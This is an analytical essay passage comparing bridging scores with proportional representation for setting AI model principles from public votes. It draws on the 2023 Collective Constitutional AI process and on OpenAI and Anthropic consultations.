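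Approval of an answer therefore means something different from approval of a statement on Polis. Someone who votes for "AI should be respectful" endorses what the statement says, so a high bridging score for it is evidence of a shared principle, whereas someone who approves of a two-sided answer about abortion endorses a way of discussing the subject. If both sides approve of that answer, a developer has good evidence for a principle such as "describe both positions on contested policies". The developer also has some reason to expect both sides to keep using the model, since approval in PARETO correlated strongly with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. But the developer can't tell from the ratings whether a chatbot should help someone obtain abortion pills, because there the chatbot has to either help or refuse.

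## Which objective suits the setting of AI values

The 2023 vote organized by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project is a useful test case because its organizers used a bridging score to choose rules for a whole model, a method they call Collective Constitutional AI. The rules they kept and dropped are relevant to most of the arguments for and against each objective.

### What the 2023 vote kept and dropped

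Huang and colleagues recruited the 1,002 participants through PureSpectrum, a survey company, and matched them to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match them by race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track it. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one of their own.

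The team's limit of 95 distinct ideas set the cutoff for the product of the two groups' approval rates at 0.723. Neither rate can exceed 1, so at least 72% of each group had to approve a statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Each principle did have majority approval, but a bare majority was far from enough. After merging overlapping statements, the team had 75 principles.

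Some statements did not make the list because few people in either group liked them. These included "AI should have emotion" and a demand that developers not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others were left out because they lacked consensus across the groups. One of these put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

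The organizers tagged eight of their 21 example statements as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart among the 75 principles. The other seven cover subjects such as free speech, marginalized communities and support for democracy. Respect for non-Western perspectives is also missing from the 75, although Anthropic's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. All the voters were from the United States.

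The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The model trained on the public's list gave survey answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than those of the model trained on Anthropic's list. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's emphasis on impartiality. It was more likely to answer contested factual questions. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, whereas the other model declined to take a view. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's list had a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about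 53% of comparisons.

### The case for bridging

The argument for choosing an AI's rules by cross-group approval has three premises:

1. People who disagree with one another use the same model, and its rules apply to all of them.
2. Such rules are legitimate and lasting only if people on opposing sides accept them.
3. If people on opposing sides approve a rule in a vote, they will probably accept it in practice.

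The Collective Intelligence Project supports the first premise in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, calling public input crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Huang and colleagues defend a version of the second, arguing that low polarization makes a subgroup less likely to reject the principles and that broad consensus is crucial for legitimacy.

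The argument that AI values need acceptance is more convincing for rules that nobody can switch off than for settings that users can change. Its weakest part is the step from approval to acceptance, because people who vote for a sentence may not accept how the model behaves as a result.

Vague principles widen this gap. One of the 75 principles is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Others favor the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse requests for erotic fiction and someone who wants it to comply can both vote for "most acceptable", but the model's response will disappoint one of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

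Developers can reduce the problem by asking about specific behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a suitable standard: a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rules. The phrase "most acceptable" would fail this test. But more specific statements would probably get lower bridging scores, so developers would have to accept a shorter list or a lower threshold.

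Another objection is that bridging gives no answer when no principle wins support across opposing groups. If the vote produced no principle for conflicts between the common good and individual liberty, the model still has to respond when one arises. Huang and colleagues concede that trade-offs between principles need much more human input. A defender of bridging can reply that it is better to leave a question open than to pretend the public has answered it. This is a good reply if users can then choose for themselves, but not if the chatbot must either help everyone or refuse everyone.

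Minorities inside a group can also go unrepresented. If everyone in the smaller group approved a statement, it could reach the threshold without the approval of 196 of the 708 people in the larger group, and these could be the same 196 people every time. For privacy and ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, so their analysis doesn't show who the dissenters were. Averaging over every divide in the votes, as Blair and colleagues propose, would make consistent dissent more visible but would not entitle the dissenters to anything.

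Finally, requiring agreement between groups may favor existing arrangements. Either group can keep a new rule off the list, and the model's current behavior then continues. One of the organizers' example statements was that AI should "actively address and rectify historical injustices". If one group considers the current behavior unjust and the other is content with it, dropping the statement gives the second group what it wants. A fairer version would put existing rules through the same vote and drop those that fail. Even then, the model would still behave in some way where it has no rule, and a bridging score doesn't indicate what that behavior should be.

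### The case for proportional shares

The argument for proportionality starts from individuals instead of opposing sides:

1. Everyone who is subject to an AI's rules has an equal claim to influence them.
2. If the same majority wins every decision, people in the minority can vote but have no influence.
3. Giving like-minded people influence in proportion to their number prevents this without favoring anyone, because each person adds the same amount to a group's share.

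Peters relies mainly on the problem of permanent losers, as in the emoji example, but bridging conflicts with a different idea, that each person should have the same influence. Huang and colleagues report that the two opinion groups had 708 and 386 members before invalid participants were removed. A vote in the smaller group therefore changed that group's approval rate 1.8 times as much as a vote in the larger group changed its own, so individuals did not have equal influence.

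People can have an equal claim to influence without getting a proportional share of the results. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for principles that people widely regard as fair, and they suggest that people may be content with principles they disagree with if the process was fair. They consider their process a step toward this because everyone had an equal ability to express views and vote. A fair process is a good reason to accept losing on some questions but a poor one for people who lose every time, so the case for proportionality depends on how often the same people end up in the minority.

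The main practical objection to proportional representation is that giving incompatible rules a share of the decisions does not produce a coherent policy. Peters suggests that when an AI agent takes high-stakes actions, models tuned to different ethical frameworks could vote on them, with a proportional rule to represent each perspective. But one action often makes sense only if another follows. Suppose an agent finds signs of fraud in private files. A framework that favors reporting wins the vote on whether to search the files for evidence, and one that favors confidentiality wins the vote on whether to send the evidence to anyone. The agent has then invaded someone's privacy and reported nothing, which neither framework would recommend. The models could vote on complete plans instead, but only one plan can win, and proportional rules for choosing a slate barely protect minorities when the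 slate has only one place.

Proportional shares may also go to harmful views. A group of 50 people out of 1,002 could claim three of 75 places if they agreed on three statements and each approved fewer than three of the winners. If those statements were instructions for the chatbot to demean another group, the number of people who wanted this would be no reason to adopt them. The usual response is to set limits first and allocate places only to statements within them. The 2023 process did this through moderation. Huang and colleagues report that the Collective Intelligence Project alone applied the criteria, which excluded hateful statements and statements about product capabilities. Such limits protect people from the worst proposals, but setting them is a contested decision that the proportional guarantee doesn't cover.

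A proportional rule also requires a defined population. In Anthropic (2023), that population was US adults who had followed the news about AI. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Under a proportional rule, recruiting more people from one country would give that country more influence. A bridging score with countries as the groups would avoid this, but someone would have to decide that countries are the right groups. Anthropic (2023) notes that developers can also tailor the method to specific communities. That makes the population easier to define, but it doesn't help with a model that is open to everyone.

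### What a proportional slate would have changed

Huang and colleagues released the votes, so anyone can rerun the selection with a proportional rule. The estimate below is based on the published threshold, not a recount. It treats the principles as 75 separate places to fill, takes the group sizes from the raw data, and assumes that people would have voted roughly as others in their group did on statements they didn't see.

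On these assumptions, the list very probably already satisfies extended justified representation (EJR). The smaller group has 35% of the people, so it could claim up to 26 of the 75 places. EJR requires only that one of its members approve 26 principles, and its members approve at least 54 (72%) on average. A faction of 100 people spread over both groups could claim six places. EJR would be violated only if every one of them approved fewer than six principles, which would mean withholding approval from more than 90% of a list that favors truthful, respectful and easily understandable responses.

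Thiele's rule would probably not have added the divisive statements either. Suppose everyone in the smaller group approved one of them and nobody in the larger group did. Each person who already approves 54 winners contributes only 1/55 of a point for another, so the statement would add about 386/55 = 7 points. At least 82% of all participants approve any statement that meets the 0.723 threshold. Even if these people already approved everything on the list, such a statement would add about 897/76 = 11.8 points.

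So a proportional slate based on approvals would probably have looked much like the bridging slate, partly because people agreed so much. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Another reason is that approving a platitude counts toward a group's share as much as approving the rule that matters most to its members.

The organizers could instead have kept the principles that nearly everyone approved, then divided a limited number of extra places between the two groups in proportion to their size. With 15 extra places, the group of 708 would have received ten and the group of 386 would have received five. The list might then have included both the statement favoring the common good and the one favoring individual liberty.

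In Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a given principle, and the developer trains the chatbot on these choices. Two opposing principles would each have determined some of the choices, so each group would have influenced part of the training. But neither group could have predicted what the chatbot would do when the principles conflicted.

### How developers use public input

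OpenAI and Anthropic both consult the public, but neither has described a binding public vote. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people and a wish for much broader input. A larger OpenAI project, published in August 2025, focused on preferences participants shared. OpenAI's rules differed from participants' views mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

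OpenAI developed its proposals in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and separately a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rules closer to participants' rankings. The model's test measures overall agreement, so it is neither a bridging score nor a proportional rule. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. It says staff from various departments approve changes to the Model Spec.

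Anthropic's recent consultations have mostly been conversations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform the constitution and says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition. Discussions can raise reasons that a vote would miss, but without a stated rule for combining the groups' views, outsiders can't tell how much weight each group received.

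Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI. On most questions, answers differed little by party, region or education. This resembles the broad agreement in the 2023 vote, but the survey did not cover what values Claude should have, so it is weak evidence of how divided people would be over specific rules.

### Four kinds of decision

*Firm limits* apply to everyone, and users cannot turn them off. At OpenAI they mostly prohibit behavior that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Proportional shares don't work here, because a limit that holds only 60% of the time doesn't stop a persistent user. Cross-group approval is a better test of whether people will accept a limit, but the developer has to decide what happens when the groups disagree. The developer can require both sides' approval either to add a limit or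 to remove one, and either side can then block that change. Requiring it for removal is safer when a mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm, while requiring it for addition is better when the main danger is needless restriction.

But approval from both sides doesn't settle how dangerous a behavior is, because that is partly a question of fact. OpenAI notes that its participants judged responses without weighing wider consequences, such as how permitting erotica might affect children's safety. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules at the higher levels of its hierarchy. That is defensible for technical judgments about risk, but less so for value judgments at the same level.

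*A list of principles* can combine both objectives. Bridging can supply the principles that people share, and a representation requirement can ensure that every large group has some of its principles on the list. This requirement is more useful for a short or divisive list than for one like the 2023 list, on which nearly everyone already approved dozens of principles. The developer also needs a rule for conflicts between principles, and people should vote on that rule too. Otherwise a group could get several principles onto the list and still lose whenever one of them conflicted with another principle.

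*Default answers on contested questions* suit bridging when the user wants information. The PARETO study found that people on both sides approve of answers that describe both positions. Bridging ignores group size, which makes sense here because members of a small camp have as much reason to want a fair description as members of a large one. If the chatbot must act, describing both positions is not enough, and the developer should look for a compromise option. If group size should count, the proportional veto is a reasonable way to choose one, provided the organizers can agree on a fair set of options.

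*Behavior that users can adjust* needs little aggregation. A user who wants blunt answers doesn't need to persuade a majority or win approval from people who prefer gentle ones. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the chatbot to "roast" them, meaning to mock them in fun. The chatbot should generally comply, although its default is to avoid abuse. In 2023, by contrast, "Choose the response that is least scary" became one of the principles for the whole model. When Huang and colleagues asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. People may well have wanted the principle as a default but not as a rule that overrides direct requests, and the vote did not distinguish between the two.

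Group size still matters a little when users can adjust the AI's behavior, because many never change the settings. If a developer can offer only a few presets, a proportional rule is a good way to choose them, and a bridging score is a good way to choose the default.

### Hybrids and their supporters

Few researchers argue that one objective is right for everything. Ovadya argues for bridging in feeds that reward division, and Stray argues for equal approval in the context of political neutrality. Peters argues for proportional rules where the same majority would otherwise keep winning, but thinks majority rules might do better at preventing factual errors. Fish and colleagues use proportionality to summarize the range of opinion, and the statements in such a summary don't have to be compatible with each other.

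The most direct hybrid is to maximize bridging among the lists that satisfy justified representation (JR). Revel, Milli and colleagues found that this requirement lowers the bridging score only slightly. Its main weakness for AI principles is that someone who approves "AI should be respectful" has all the representation that JR guarantees, even if they disagree with every other principle on the list. A more demanding hybrid would use bridging to fill part of the list, then apply extended justified representation (EJR) to the remaining places, counting only statements that the groups disagree about. This would give minorities more representation but would also bring back the problem of conflicting principles.

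Weyl and colleagues propose a different combination for social media, in which platforms promote content that communities have in common and also give each relevant community a fair share of attention. They take this from the Hutchins Commission, which set out standards for the American press in 1947. In their summary, the commission defined news as what people across a diverse society can agree on, and wanted the press to represent divisive opinion with balance. A chatbot that followed this approach would use bridging to choose the rules of a discussion and balance to present the views within it. The analogy doesn't extend to refusals, because a chatbot can't both grant and refuse a request in the way a newspaper can print two opposing opinions.

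Revel and Pénigaud object to using any such method for binding decisions. They argue that there is no collective will for an algorithm to discover, only more or less reasonable representations of it, and that these should guide decisions, not dictate them. The evidence from 2023 supports some of this caution, because the results depended on the screening questions, the moderators, the clustering and a threshold that the team took from the length of Anthropic's list.

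But if public votes are only advisory, the companies keep the final decision. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure for independent experts was 43%. A developer could keep control of safety limits and still commit in advance to publishing the votes, the selection rule and its reasons each time it departs from the result. Then people could at least see whether a principle failed because the public was divided or because the company rejected it.
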